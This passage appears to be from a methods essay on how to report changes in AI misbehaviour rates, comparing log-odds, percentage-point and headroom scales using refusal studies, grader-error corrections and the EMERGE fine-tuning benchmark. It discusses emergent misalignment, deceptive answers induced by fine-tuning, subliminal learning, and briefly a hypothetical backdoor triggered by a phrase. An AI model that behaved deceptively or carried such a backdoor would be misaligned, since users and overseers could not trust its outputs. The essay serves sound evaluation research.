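There is some similar evidence for trained weights. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, scaled a fine-tuned change in a model's weights up and down, and found that log-odds rose roughly in proportion to the scale at first and then levelled off. However, they measured the log-odds between two prepared answers, not how often the model generated either kind of answer.

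### Mixing the logits of two models

A 2026 experiment used generated responses to study how often Qwen 3 4B, a small model that refuses most harmful requests, complies with them. The researchers took a weighted average of its logits and those of a copy that lacked the internal direction behind refusals, then sampled responses from the combined logits. As they gave the original model more weight, compliance fell, and the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line wherever the rate was below 50%. They extended this line to the original model alone to predict which requests it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The predictions were as accurate as those from ordinary sampling and required up to 30 times fewer responses.

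This is impressive for responses of many tokens, because softmax guarantees a straight line only for the log-odds between two individual tokens. But it doesn't favour log-odds over the plain logarithm of the rate, since the two are nearly equal when rates are low. The researchers describe the straight line as an empirical regularity that may fail in other settings. The method also needs a second model in which the behaviour is common, and it can go wrong if the two models misbehave in different ways. Suppose the original model insults users with one word once in 100,000 responses and with another once in a million, while the altered copy uses only the second word. The line would then follow the rate of the second word and leave out most of the insults.

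The researchers also fitted a separate line for each request. Each request could follow a straight line even if the slope were steep for some and shallow for others, so the experiment doesn't show that the same change to a model produces the same shift on every request.

An earlier attempt to extrapolate from logits did less well. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) estimated how often small models would output particular tokens on random inputs, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Fitting a distribution to the logits and extrapolating into its tail beat ordinary sampling, but it was less accurate than importance sampling, which favors inputs that make the token likely and then corrects for their overrepresentation.

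Researchers can also extrapolate beyond the trained model. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes subtracting the logits before training from those after training, then adding a multiple of this difference to the trained model's logits. In one test, a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad, gave a harmful response to an unrelated prompt once in 10,000 attempts. Adding 0.3 times the difference raised the rate to one in 30.

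We can use these figures to check whether the log-odds of the whole behaviour move in a straight line. The rise from one in 10,000 to one in 30 is a log-odds shift of 5.8. If 0.3 of the training effect produces that shift, the full effect should be about 19.5, which would put the rate before training at one in three trillion. That is hard to believe of a model with one billion parameters. Top-p sampling is one likely reason for the discrepancy, because amplification can lift harmful tokens over the cut-off. Goodfire recommends amplification for finding undesired behaviours but warns that it would overestimate how common they are.

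### Behaviours that take several choices

Even if training did shift every relevant token by the same amount, the behaviour as a whole might not shift equally. Suppose a harmful response requires three successive wrong choices, and training raises the log-odds of each by exactly 1.0. The model might have to start answering, then include the dangerous details, then leave out any correction. The first two rows of the table show the effect on the whole behaviour. The last two show the effect if any one wrong choice is enough to make the response harmful.

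| Wrong choices needed | Probability of each before training | Rate of the behaviour before | After | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 50% | 12.5% | 39.1% | 1.50 |
| All three | 4.7% (log-odds of −3) | 0.011% | 0.17% | 2.77 |
| Any one | 50% | 87.5% | 98.1% | 1.97 |
| Any one | 4.7% (log-odds of −3) | 13.6% | 31.7% | 1.08 |

When the behaviour requires all three wrong choices, the shift approaches 3.0 if each is very rare and 1.0 if each is nearly certain. When one wrong choice is enough, the pattern reverses. An analyst who saw only the behaviour rates could conclude that training had affected one set of prompts much more than another, even though it had changed every choice equally.

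This can change the answer in the running example, where the log-odds of compliance fell further on the new prompts than on the familiar ones (−1.69 against −1.39). Suppose the model must make three choices to comply, each with the same probability. That probability is then the cube root of the compliance rate. It fell from 79.4% to 58.5% on the familiar prompts, a log-odds shift of −1.00, and from 46.4% to 27.1% on the new ones, a shift of −0.84. So the effect on each choice was larger on the familiar prompts. The order also reverses with only two choices.

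Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a general formula for small changes in the logits. At each point in a response, let *p* be the probability that the finished response will be aligned, given the text so far. The effect of a change at that point on the overall rate is the product of three things:

- the probability of reaching that point,
- *p*(1 − *p*), and
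- a term that depends on the context, which measures how far the change favours tokens typical of aligned responses.

At the first token, *p* is the overall rate. Converting a small change in this rate to log-odds divides it by the same *p*(1 − *p*), leaving only the context term. If the first few words determine whether the response will be aligned, *p* is close to 0 or 1 from then on, and later tokens add almost nothing. The log-odds shift of the behaviour is then close to the context term.

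Refusals probably come closest to this case. Huang and colleagues connect their formula to earlier findings that alignment depends mostly on the first few tokens of a response. A response that turns harmful halfway through does not fit that pattern. Even for refusals, the context term can differ between prompts.

### What the grader adds

Softmax applies to tokens, but a published behaviour rate counts a grader's labels. Suppose the grader catches a share *q*₁ of the responses that show the behaviour and correctly clears a share *q*₀ of those that don't. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the standard formula for the expected rate of positive labels:

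graded rate = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) × true rate + (1 − *q*₀).

Because this is a straight line, grading errors multiply every percentage-point difference by the same constant. The comparison between two differences survives, as long as the grader is equally accurate on both sets of prompts. Log-odds shifts have no such protection. Here is the running example with a grader that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

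| Prompts | True rates | Graded rates | Graded percentage-point difference | True log-odds shift | Graded log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% to 20% | 46.0% to 19.6% | −26.4 | −1.39 | −1.25 |
| New | 10% to 2% | 10.8% to 3.8% | −7.0 | −1.69 | −1.13 |

The true log-odds shift is larger on the new prompts, but the graded log-odds shift is larger on the familiar ones. The percentage-point difference is 3.75 times as large on the familiar prompts with both the true and the graded rates. Most of the error in the graded shifts comes from the last rate on the new prompts, where more than half of the responses flagged as harmful are harmless. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that false positives dominate the error when content is rare.

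An analyst who knows the grader's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate before converting to log-odds. Without that correction, a comparison of log-odds shifts at low rates may mostly reflect the grader's errors.

### A behaviour that switches on in a fixed share of cases

Training might also work by some means other than adding a constant to the behaviour's log-odds. Suppose fine-tuning leads a model to adopt a harmful persona in 20% of its responses, whatever the prompt, and to behave as before in the rest. If the persona always produces the behaviour, a baseline rate *p* becomes *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*). A rate of 1% rises to 20.8%, and 50% rises to 60%. The log-odds shifts are 3.26 and 0.41, but the headroom-normalised shift is 0.2 in both cases, because this mechanism keeps the survival ratio constant.

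Softmax doesn't rule this out. The model might select the persona with one early token, whose probability rises from almost zero to 20% on every prompt. The log-odds of that token would then shift by about the same amount on every prompt, but the log-odds of the behaviour would shift by very different amounts. A hidden backdoor would have the same effect if its trigger phrase appeared in a fifth of the prompts in every set, whatever the set's baseline.

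Bigelow and colleagues found that the same steering on yes-or-no questions had similar effects in log-odds at low and high baselines, which counts against this mechanism in that setting. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data might still work this way, but we can't determine from the softmax formula whether it does.

### Likelihoods compared with generated behaviour

Researchers sometimes calculate how likely a model is to produce each of two prepared answers, one aligned and one misaligned, instead of generating answers and grading them. This measurement seems closer to the logits. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports both kinds of measurement for three fine-tunes of the same model. The preference shift in the table is the change in the average log-probability per token of the misaligned answer, minus the same change for the aligned answer.

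| Training data | Misaligned responses out of 1,344 | Rate | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 360 | 26.8% | 0.448 |
| Risky financial advice | 464 | 34.5% | 0.470 |
| Extreme sports | 367 | 27.3% | 0.412 |

The finance model ranks first on both measures, but the medical and sports models swap places. The swap is weak evidence because these two models differ by only seven responses, which is well within chance, and their preference shifts were both 0.290 on a smaller set of ten answer pairs. The two measures also used different prompts, and the medical model generated all the prepared answers, which may have raised its score.

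In another comparison, both measures put the three models in the same order. The researchers identified five internal components in each model that seemed to contribute to misalignment. Switching them off reduced the preference for misaligned answers by 0.066 in the medical model, 0.148 in the finance model and 0.110 in the sports model. Replacing them with the original model's components reduced the rate of misaligned responses by 16.0, 38.2 and 30.6 percentage points respectively. The interventions and prompts differed slightly between the two tests.

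A likelihood measure can therefore be a useful clue, but its size is hard to interpret. If both answers were 100 tokens long, a preference shift of 0.448 per token would multiply the odds of one exact answer over the other by exp(44.8), or more than 10¹⁹. Yet the rate of misaligned responses, which depends on every answer the model might give, was only 26.8%. So a shift in the log-odds between two prepared answers should not be reported as a log-odds shift in the behaviour.

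### When log-odds are a reasonable default

The case for log-odds is strongest when a single token determines the outcome and the researcher reads its probability directly, as with yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. Log-odds are also a sensible first choice for refusals if the opening words determine whether the model refuses and the grader makes few mistakes at the refusal rates being measured. Even in these cases, the idea that training shifts log-odds equally on different kinds of prompt is a hypothesis to check against data.

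When a grader labels long responses, the way models compute probabilities gives little reason to prefer log-odds to other scales. The second researcher in the running example can correctly report that the odds of compliance fell by a larger factor on the new prompts. The researcher would need evidence about how these requests lead to compliance to claim that training had a stronger underlying effect there, because two successive choices or a 2% false-positive rate would be enough to reverse the ranking.

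## Rates near zero or one

Log-odds stretch both ends of the probability scale, so comparisons in log-odds often depend on the rates a study measures least precisely. A study's floor is the lowest rate it can show, and its ceiling is the highest.

Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 0 of 400 responses, both before and after training. The true rate may be close to zero, or the sample may be too small to detect a change. If training raised the rate from 0.01% to 0.1%, samples of this size would still both contain zero cases almost two thirds of the time. The grader may also fail to recognise the behaviour, in which case a larger sample would not help. An observed rate of 100% can have the same three explanations.

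### What rescaling can and can't fix

Using log-odds can help when the true rate is near zero or one and the study measures it well, because log-odds make a tenfold rise from a very low rate obvious. In *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, Šimkovic and Träuble (2019) simulated many data sets with values near a bound. Standard tests generally worked best when the data were first transformed to suit their bounds, using logarithms for data with only a floor and log-odds for data with both a floor and a ceiling.

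Rescaling can't separate rates that look equal because of the sample or the grader, since any function of the observed rate gives equal results for equal rates. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, showed this with simulated exams. Choi raised the average ability of the examinees until 24.7% of them answered every question correctly, then estimated their abilities on an unbounded logistic scale and on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the top fifth of examinees, both scales gave an average of 43.3 distinct estimates. The correlation between estimated and true rankings in this group fell from about 0.54 to 0.28 on both scales. Choi concludes that a ceiling is a loss of information in the data, not a defect of the scale.

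Wagenmakers and colleagues call floor and ceiling effects "merely a manifestation" of the general problem of scale. That is right when the true rates are near zero or one, but a small sample or a poor grader adds a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on the scale.

### Zero counts

Suppose a behaviour goes from 0 of 400 responses to 12 of 400. The log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so many analysts add a small number to the count of responses with the behaviour and to the count without it. This is a continuity correction. The usual amount is 0.5, but the result depends heavily on the choice:

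| Amount added to each count | Estimated baseline rate | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12% | 3.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025% | 7.12 |
| 0.0025 | 0.0006% | 8.51 |

The choice in the last row has published precedent. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* describes a correction that adds one divided by the size of the opposite group, which is 1/400 here. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* lists a rule that adds each group's share of the total sample, which is 0.5 when the groups are the same size.

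How analysts handle trials with no events can change a medical conclusion. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* examines trials of heparin for preventing non-fatal pulmonary embolism. The treatment effect was statistically significant when the analysts left out trials with no events in either group, but not when they included those trials and used a correction based on the size of the opposite group.

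Even with a fixed correction of 0.5, the estimated shift depends on the sample size. If the developer collected ten times as many responses and found 0 of 4,000 before training and 120 of 4,000 after, the shift would rise from 3.25 to 5.52. A larger sample supports a lower baseline, but the exact figure still comes from the correction.

An upper bound on the baseline rate is more informative. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no cases in *n* independent responses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. The bound is about 0.75% for 0 of 400 and much higher for small samples. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by a grader and found that none were genuine, but the true share could still be as high as 12%.

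If the true baseline is 0.75% and the final rate is exactly 3%, the log-odds shift is only 1.41. An exact 95% confidence interval for the shift, allowing for chance in both counts, starts at about 1.0 and has no upper limit.

A second behaviour goes from 5% to 25%, or from 20 of 400 responses to 100 of 400. Its log-odds shift is 1.85, with a 95% interval from 1.34 to 2.35. The second behaviour clearly rose more in percentage points, by 20 points against about 3 for the first. Which rose more in log-odds depends on the first behaviour's unknown baseline. With a final rate of 3%, the first behaviour's shift is larger if its baseline was below 0.49% and smaller if it was above. A baseline of 0.49% would produce 0 of 400 about 14% of the time, so the data can't establish which log-odds shift is larger.

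A Bayesian analysis can replace the continuity correction with a prior, a distribution that describes which baseline rates were plausible before the study. But when the count is zero, the prior has a large influence too. Two common defaults are the uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. With the final rate again fixed at 3%, the results are:

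| Prior on the baseline | Median log-odds shift | Probability that the shift exceeds 1.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.9 | 86% |
| Jeffreys | 4.0 | 95% |

Reporting only the second row could make the order appear established at the conventional 95% level. The analyst should therefore state the prior and show whether another reasonable prior changes the conclusion.

### False positives create a floor

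A grader that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses reports a rate of about 2% even if the model never misbehaves. Suppose this grader catches every harmful response, and training raises the true rate from 0.1% to 1%. The graded rate then rises from 2.1% to 3.0%. The true log-odds shift is 2.31, but the graded shift is only 0.36. The percentage-point difference barely changes (0.88 instead of 0.90), but it is harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding the rise statistically significant, a study needs roughly 5,000 responses before training and 5,000 after, compared with about 1,100 each with a perfect grader.

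Missed responses cause much less trouble at low rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that missed most of the real failures of AI agents handling transactions. Suppose a grader catches only a fifth of harmful responses but never flags a harmless one. A true rise from 0.1% to 1% then appears as 0.02% to 0.2%. The log-odds shift is still about 2.3, because both rates shrink by the same factor and odds nearly equal probabilities when rates are this low. At high rates, the shift is distorted because the measured rate can't exceed 20%. A true rise from 50% to 90% appears as 10% to 18%, and the log-odds shift falls from 2.20 to 0.68.

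Researchers therefore need to know which kind of error their grader makes more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle human rights, three of the four graders missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, in one case by twenty to one. The fourth, ChatGPT, had more false alarms than misses.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in a form that suits harmful behaviour:

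true rate = (graded rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

The detection rate is the share of harmful responses that the grader catches. In the example above, the corrected baseline is (2.098% − 2%)/(100% − 2%) = 0.1%, which is right. But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a slight error in the assumed false-positive rate has a large effect:

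| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected rate before | Corrected rate after | Percentage-point difference | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.61% | 1.50% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 2.0% (correct) | 0.10% | 1.00% | 0.90 | 2.31 |
| 2.05% | 0.05% | 0.95% | 0.90 | 2.97 |
| 2.1% | −0.002% | 0.90% | 0.90 | Undefined |

The percentage-point difference is the same in every row because an error in the false-positive rate moves both corrected rates by almost the same amount. The shift in log-odds more than triples and then becomes undefined.

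Few studies measure their grader's false-positive rate this precisely. Estimating a rate of 2% to within 0.05 percentage points would require people to label about 300,000 harmless responses. Real calibration sets are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, and checked its judgments on 164 pairs. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 9%.

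Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, and a method for choosing how many harmful and harmless responses people should label. When the behaviour is rare, nearly all the labelled responses should be harmless. For a true rate of 1%, a false-positive rate of 2% and a detection rate of 90%, their variance formula implies labelling about 46 harmless responses for every harmful one.

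Correcting a low rate for misclassification can leave it very uncertain. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, analysed rapid HIV tests from 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom twelve (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for test errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which the researchers took from a validation study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

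The problem also affected an early study of Covid-19 in Santa Clara County, California, where 50 of 3,330 people tested positive for antibodies. The researchers adjusted the raw 1.5% for the make-up of the sample and reported a range of 2.5% to 4.2%. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) reanalysed the raw counts together with the test's error data, which included 2 false positives among 401 people known to be uninfected. With uniform priors on the infection rate and on the test's sensitivity and specificity, the 95% interval was 0% to 1.8%.

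Bayesian estimates can't be negative, but they depend on their assumptions. When Gelman and Carpenter allowed the test's accuracy to vary between studies, with weak priors on how much, the interval's upper limit rose to 16%. Only three studies had measured how many infections the test detected, too few to rule out a test that missed most of them. A stronger prior, under which accuracy varied little, gave an interval of 0.1% to 2.1%.

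All these corrections also assume that the analyst uses the grader's correct error rates for each model. Suppose training leaves the true rate at 0.1% but changes the model's style, so that the grader wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses instead of 2%. The graded rate rises from 2.1% to 3.1%, much like the rise produced by the real tenfold increase in the earlier example.

A grader's error rates can change with information that should not affect its scores. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, showed graders the same answers with and without a note giving a low score from an earlier review. For one grader, the note lowered the share of acceptable scores by 22 percentage points. The experiment did not compare a model before and after training.

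It is safest to estimate the grader's error rates separately before and after training. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' accuracy on biology questions. With one grader, the gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was better. In some of the paper's simulations, correcting with shared error rates was worse than not correcting at all.

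### False nulls and hidden differences

When one model's rate is near zero, training can appear to have affected another model but not that one. Suppose training raises the log-odds of a behaviour by 1.5 in two models. The rate rises from 10% to 33% in model A, and from 0.05% to 0.22% in model B. With 400 responses from each model before training and 400 after, the expected counts in model A are about 40 and 133. In model B, there is a one in three chance of finding no cases either before or after training. If model B has no cases before training, at least six must appear afterwards for a standard exact test to find a significant rise, but the expected number is 0.9.

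The researcher might then report that training had "no effect on model B". The measured rates pass the nesting test, because a rise in one model and no change in the other is an interaction on every scale. But the true intervals are separate, so the scale determines which effect is larger. The data do support the narrower claim that the rate rose by more percentage points in model A, because model B's final rate is unlikely to exceed 0.75%.

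Ceilings can hide real differences in the same way. Suppose two models, each given a different kind of safety training, both refuse all 400 harmful requests in a test. One might still comply with one request in 1,000 and the other with one in 10,000. Over a million such requests, the first would give about 1,000 harmful responses and the second about 100. Telling these rates apart would take roughly 10,000 responses from each model. The floor effect in *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* may likewise have hidden faster forgetting among people who had practised less.

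A ceiling on scores can make an average appear to change when the true average has not. In *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression with ceiling or floor*, Wang and Li (2025) simulated people who took a test twice, with the same true average each time but more varied true scores the second time. The ceiling lowered the second set of scores more, so the observed average fell. With 100 people, an ordinary significance test wrongly found a change in 18% of simulations when a tenth of the first scores were at the ceiling, and in 46% when three tenths were. The rate should have been 5%, and it stayed close to that when the two sets of scores were equally varied. A study that averages a grader's scores from 0 to 100 could have the same problem if many responses receive the maximum.

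Wang and Li recommend Tobit models, which treat a maximum score as "at least this high" and use an assumed bell curve to estimate how far above the maximum scores would go. In their example, 96 people tried to recall a list of 12 words on two occasions, and more than a third of the scores were perfect. The ordinary test showed a statistically insignificant improvement of 0.18 words (p = 0.094), while the Tobit model showed an improvement of 0.38 (p = 0.045). The extra improvement comes from the assumed shape of the curve above 12, which can't be checked with these data.

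### Getting away from the bound

If the sample is too small, the simplest remedy is to collect more responses where the count is lowest. At low rates, the standard error of the log-odds is about one divided by the square root of the number of cases, so four cases give a standard error of 0.5 and 25 cases give 0.2. At a rate of 0.1%, getting 25 cases takes about 25,000 responses. In the comparison between the two behaviours above, 3,600 more responses from the untrained model might show whether its baseline was nearer 0.05% or 0.5%. Extra responses about the second behaviour would not help with this.

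Collecting more responses won't remove a grader's false positives, but people can remove them by checking the responses that the grader flags. In the example with a 2% false-positive rate, 5,000 responses before training and 5,000 after would produce about 254 flags, few enough to read. Once the false positives are removed, the only grading errors left are missed cases, and these hardly affect the log-odds shift at low rates if the grader misses the same share before and after training. If the grader can't recognise the behaviour at all, the researchers need another grader, or people need to read a sample of unflagged responses.

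Researchers can also choose prompts that move the baseline away from zero or one. If a model refuses every request in a safety test, more persuasive requests might produce some compliance. If it nearly always complies, they can use requests that are easier to refuse. They should then measure the baseline with fresh responses, because prompts that produced the behaviour by chance the first time will tend to produce less of it the next time, even without training. Training may also affect responses to the new prompts differently. A log-odds shift of 1.5 from a baseline of 30% doesn't establish the same shift on the original prompts, where the baseline was close to zero.

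## Published fine-tuning results read on several scales

EMERGE, the benchmark of eight misaligned behaviours, ranks models by headroom-normalised shifts. Domingues and colleagues also published every model's baseline rates and raw differences, so anyone can convert the results to another scale and apply the nesting test.

They fine-tuned eight models with publicly available weights on each of 13 datasets, such as insecure code or incorrect legal advice, with one training run per combination. Before testing, they removed prompts on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice was asked no medical questions. The published rates and shifts for each behaviour are averages over the datasets.

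### Deception in eight models

The deception prompts give the model a scenario, and the graders check whether its answer contradicts a known fact. In the table, each rate after training is the baseline rate plus the average raw difference, and the log-odds shift is calculated from the baseline rate and the rate after training. The rate after training and the log-odds shift are therefore approximate.

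| Model | Before | After | Percentage-point difference | Log-odds shift | Headroom-normalised shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 57.8% | 85.1% | 27.3 | 1.43 | 0.641 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.1% | 75.4% | 35.3 | 1.52 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.7% | 75.2% | 34.5 | 1.49 | 0.583 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.0% | 69.7% | 23.7 | 0.99 | 0.446 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70.3% | 82.6% | 12.3 | 0.70 | 0.425 |
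| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 74.2% | 17.8 | 0.80 | 0.408 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.2% | 71.3% | 14.1 | 0.62 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.3% | 62.5% | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

(Domingues and colleagues give the range of deception baselines as 46% to 70% in their text, but their table of baselines puts both Gemma 3 models near 40%.)

Ministral-3-14B has the largest shift by headroom, while Gemma-3-12B has the largest in percentage points and in log-odds. Ministral rises from 57.8% to 85.1%, and Gemma rises from 40.1% to 75.4%. Both cover the range from 57.8% to 75.4%, so their shifts differ only because of Ministral's rise above that range and Gemma's rise below it. Gemma's is larger in percentage points (17.7 against 9.7), but Ministral's removes a larger share of the good answers that were left.

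Training added more deceptive answers to Gemma's output (353 per thousand) than to Ministral's (273), but it turned a larger share of Ministral's honest answers into deceptive ones (about 64%, compared with 59%). The percentages are correct only if training never made a deceptive answer honest, which is doubtful because fine-tuning on good answers to the same training prompts lowered deception on average.

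Ministral's lead by headroom is too large to come from chance in the choice of test prompts, since the 95% intervals for the shifts don't overlap (0.628 to 0.655 for Ministral and 0.574 to 0.599 for Gemma). The intervals don't cover differences between training runs, because each model had only one run per dataset. Gemma's lead in log-odds is more fragile and would disappear if Ministral's final rate were 86.2% instead of 85.1%.

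Averaging over datasets adds a further problem for log-odds. Suppose half the datasets raised Ministral's rate to 99% and the other half to 71%. The average final rate would still be 85%, but the average of the separate log-odds shifts would be 2.43, while the shift calculated from the average rate would be 1.42. Percentage-point differences and headroom-normalised shifts avoid this problem when every dataset has the same baseline, because both are linear in the final rate. In EMERGE the baseline varies slightly, since different datasets remove different test prompts, but recalculating the headroom-normalised shifts for deception from the average rates gives results within about 0.01 of the published ones.

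Gemma-4-31B's rank changes even more with the scale. It ranks fifth of the eight models by headroom, sixth in log-odds and seventh in percentage points. Domingues and colleagues single out its deception shift of 0.425 as an exception to its low overall benchmark score (0.079). But its baseline was the highest of all, so a rise of 12 points used up a large part of the remaining room.

Many of the other comparisons hold on every scale, because in 15 of the 28 pairs of models one interval lies inside the other. Gemma-3-12B's interval contains those of Llama-3.3-70B and all three Qwen models, so its deception rate rose more than theirs on every scale. It also contains Gemma-3-4B's, but only by 0.6 points at one end and 0.2 at the other, so it would be safer to call those two models tied.

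### Deception compared with other behaviours

Domingues and colleagues report that deception had the largest shift in nine of the 13 datasets. That result depends heavily on dividing by headroom. Averaged over the eight models, the headroom-normalised shift is 0.43 for deception and 0.27 for hallucination, the next largest. In percentage points, deception rose by 20.7, the fourth-largest increase after anti-human sentiment (23.2) and discrimination and abusive content (about 21 each).

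The figures for Llama-3.3-70B show why:

| Behaviour | Before | After | Percentage-point difference | Log-odds shift | Headroom-normalised shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 46.0% | 69.7% | 23.7 | 0.99 | 0.446 |
| Hallucination | 18.1% | 51.5% | 33.4 | 1.57 | 0.406 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.0% | 35.4% | 35.4 | 7 or more | 0.354 |
| Discrimination | 12.3% | 41.5% | 29.2 | 1.62 | 0.333 |
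| Abusive content | 0.5% | 31.4% | 30.9 | 4.51 | 0.311 |
| Dangerous content | 8.2% | 33.9% | 25.7 | 1.75 | 0.275 |
| Sycophancy | 18.7% | 29.3% | 10.6 | 0.59 | 0.127 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 6.5% | 14.2% | 7.7 | 0.87 | 0.080 |

Deception has the largest shift by headroom but only the sixth largest in percentage points and in log-odds. The range it moved through neither contains nor lies inside any other behaviour's range, so its rank depends entirely on the scale. Sycophancy rose from 18.7% to 29.3%. Five of the other behaviours rose through that whole range, so sycophancy rose less than they did on every scale.

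The headroom measure suits a claim about the share of good responses that training made bad, but it doesn't support a claim that fine-tuning increases deception more than other behaviours in general. Domingues and colleagues caution readers to interpret the deception figures in light of the high baselines. The direction of the effect is more certain, since the rate of deception clearly rose in seven of the eight models.

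Log-odds would be a poor basis for the leaderboard. Six of the eight models had a baseline of 0.0% for anti-human sentiment, so their log-odds shifts would depend on how the analyst treated rates too small to show after rounding. Of the other two, Gemma-3-12B went from 0.1% to 24.2% and Gemma-3-4B from 0.6% to 25.9%. The rise is slightly larger for Gemma-3-4B in percentage points and as a share of headroom, but much larger for Gemma-3-12B in log-odds (5.8 against 4.1). That log-odds gap comes from the difference in baselines, which were only about 4 and 24 responses out of 4,020 (402 prompts with ten responses each).

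### The overall ranking of models

Averaging each model's eight raw percentage-point differences puts all eight models in the same order as the EMERGE leaderboard. The mean is 45.1 points for Ministral-3-14B, 24.6 for Llama-3.3-70B and 17.3 for Qwen3-8B. Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-32B are close together on both measures, with mean differences of 15.9, 15.3 and 14.9 points.

Domingues and colleagues also tested whether the ranking depended on the graders' cut-offs by trying 15 combinations of the cut-offs for coherence and misalignment. The only changes were swaps between neighbouring models in the middle of the table. This is a useful check on the grading, but it doesn't test whether the ranking depends on the choice of scale.

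The comparison has other weaknesses that rescaling can't fix. Ministral-3-14B scored 6.7 percentage points lower on tests of general capability after training, and the share of its responses that were coherent fell by 23 points. Some of its apparent misalignment may therefore be incompetence, and its rates after training come from a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of responses.

Results from the older measure of emergent misalignment are even harder to check on other scales. Most studies have reported the share of misaligned answers to a short list of open questions, often just eight. Domingues and colleagues gave these eight questions to all 104 fine-tuned models but not to the original models, so there is no baseline for calculating a shift. The final rates correlated well with the average headroom-normalised shift (0.84), and if every model started close to zero, they are also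 nearly equal to the percentage-point differences. But if one model started at 0.01% and another at 0.1%, and both finished at 10%, their log-odds shifts would be 7.0 and 4.7.

### A comparison on which most scales agree

On hallucination, Ministral-3-14B went from 30.5% to 81.0%, while Llama-3.3-70B went from 18.1% to 51.5%. The effect on Ministral is larger in percentage points (50.5 against 33.4), in log-odds (2.27 against 1.57) and as a fraction of the room left below 100% (0.73 against 0.41). From these three comparisons, an analyst might reasonably conclude that the scale doesn't matter here.

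Llama started lower, however, so the intervals don't nest. One common measure, the ratio of the final rate to the initial rate, reverses the order, at 2.85 in Llama and 2.66 in Ministral. This is a weaker challenge than the one over deception, because the two ratios are close and three other measures give the opposite order. The researcher can say that the effect was larger in Ministral on most common scales, and should give the four rates.

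Capability loss is probably a greater concern. The graders count an answer as a hallucination when it conflicts with a reference answer, so a model that has forgotten facts will seem more misaligned. Across all the fine-tuned models, larger losses of capability tended to accompany larger rises in hallucination, but the correlation was weak (−0.27).

The result for the same two models is clearer on discrimination, where Ministral went from 10.2% to 73.0% and Llama from 12.3% to 41.5%. Ministral's range contains Llama's, so the effect on Ministral was larger on every scale. The baselines are only 2.1 points apart, but even if their true order were reversed, Ministral's effect would still be larger on any ordinary scale because of its extra rise from 41.5% to 73.0%.

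### Preferences for politicians and animals

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced subliminal learning and reported their main comparisons in log-odds. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, actor or politician, then had it generate number sequences or chess moves. After filtering the output, they trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 examples. They trained a control student on the output of a model without that instruction. They then asked the students to name a favourite, sampling 100 responses to each of 50 versions of the question.

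They therefore compare two students, using the control student's rate in place of the baseline. The nesting test works the same way.

In the largest example they discuss, the share of answers naming Donald Trump rises from 0.06% to 78%. With 5,000 responses, 0.06% is three responses, and an exact 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.012% to 0.175%. That uncertainty alone would put the log-odds shift anywhere from 7.6 to 10.3, but it would barely change the percentage-point difference.

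In their warning about baselines, van der Weijden and colleagues add that a name the control student often gives has little room to grow. This is truer of percentage points than of log-odds. Trump's name gained 8.6 in log-odds, and a name that starts at 50% could gain as much, but only by reaching 99.98%. If the student still gave a different answer once in a thousand times, the gain would be only 6.9.

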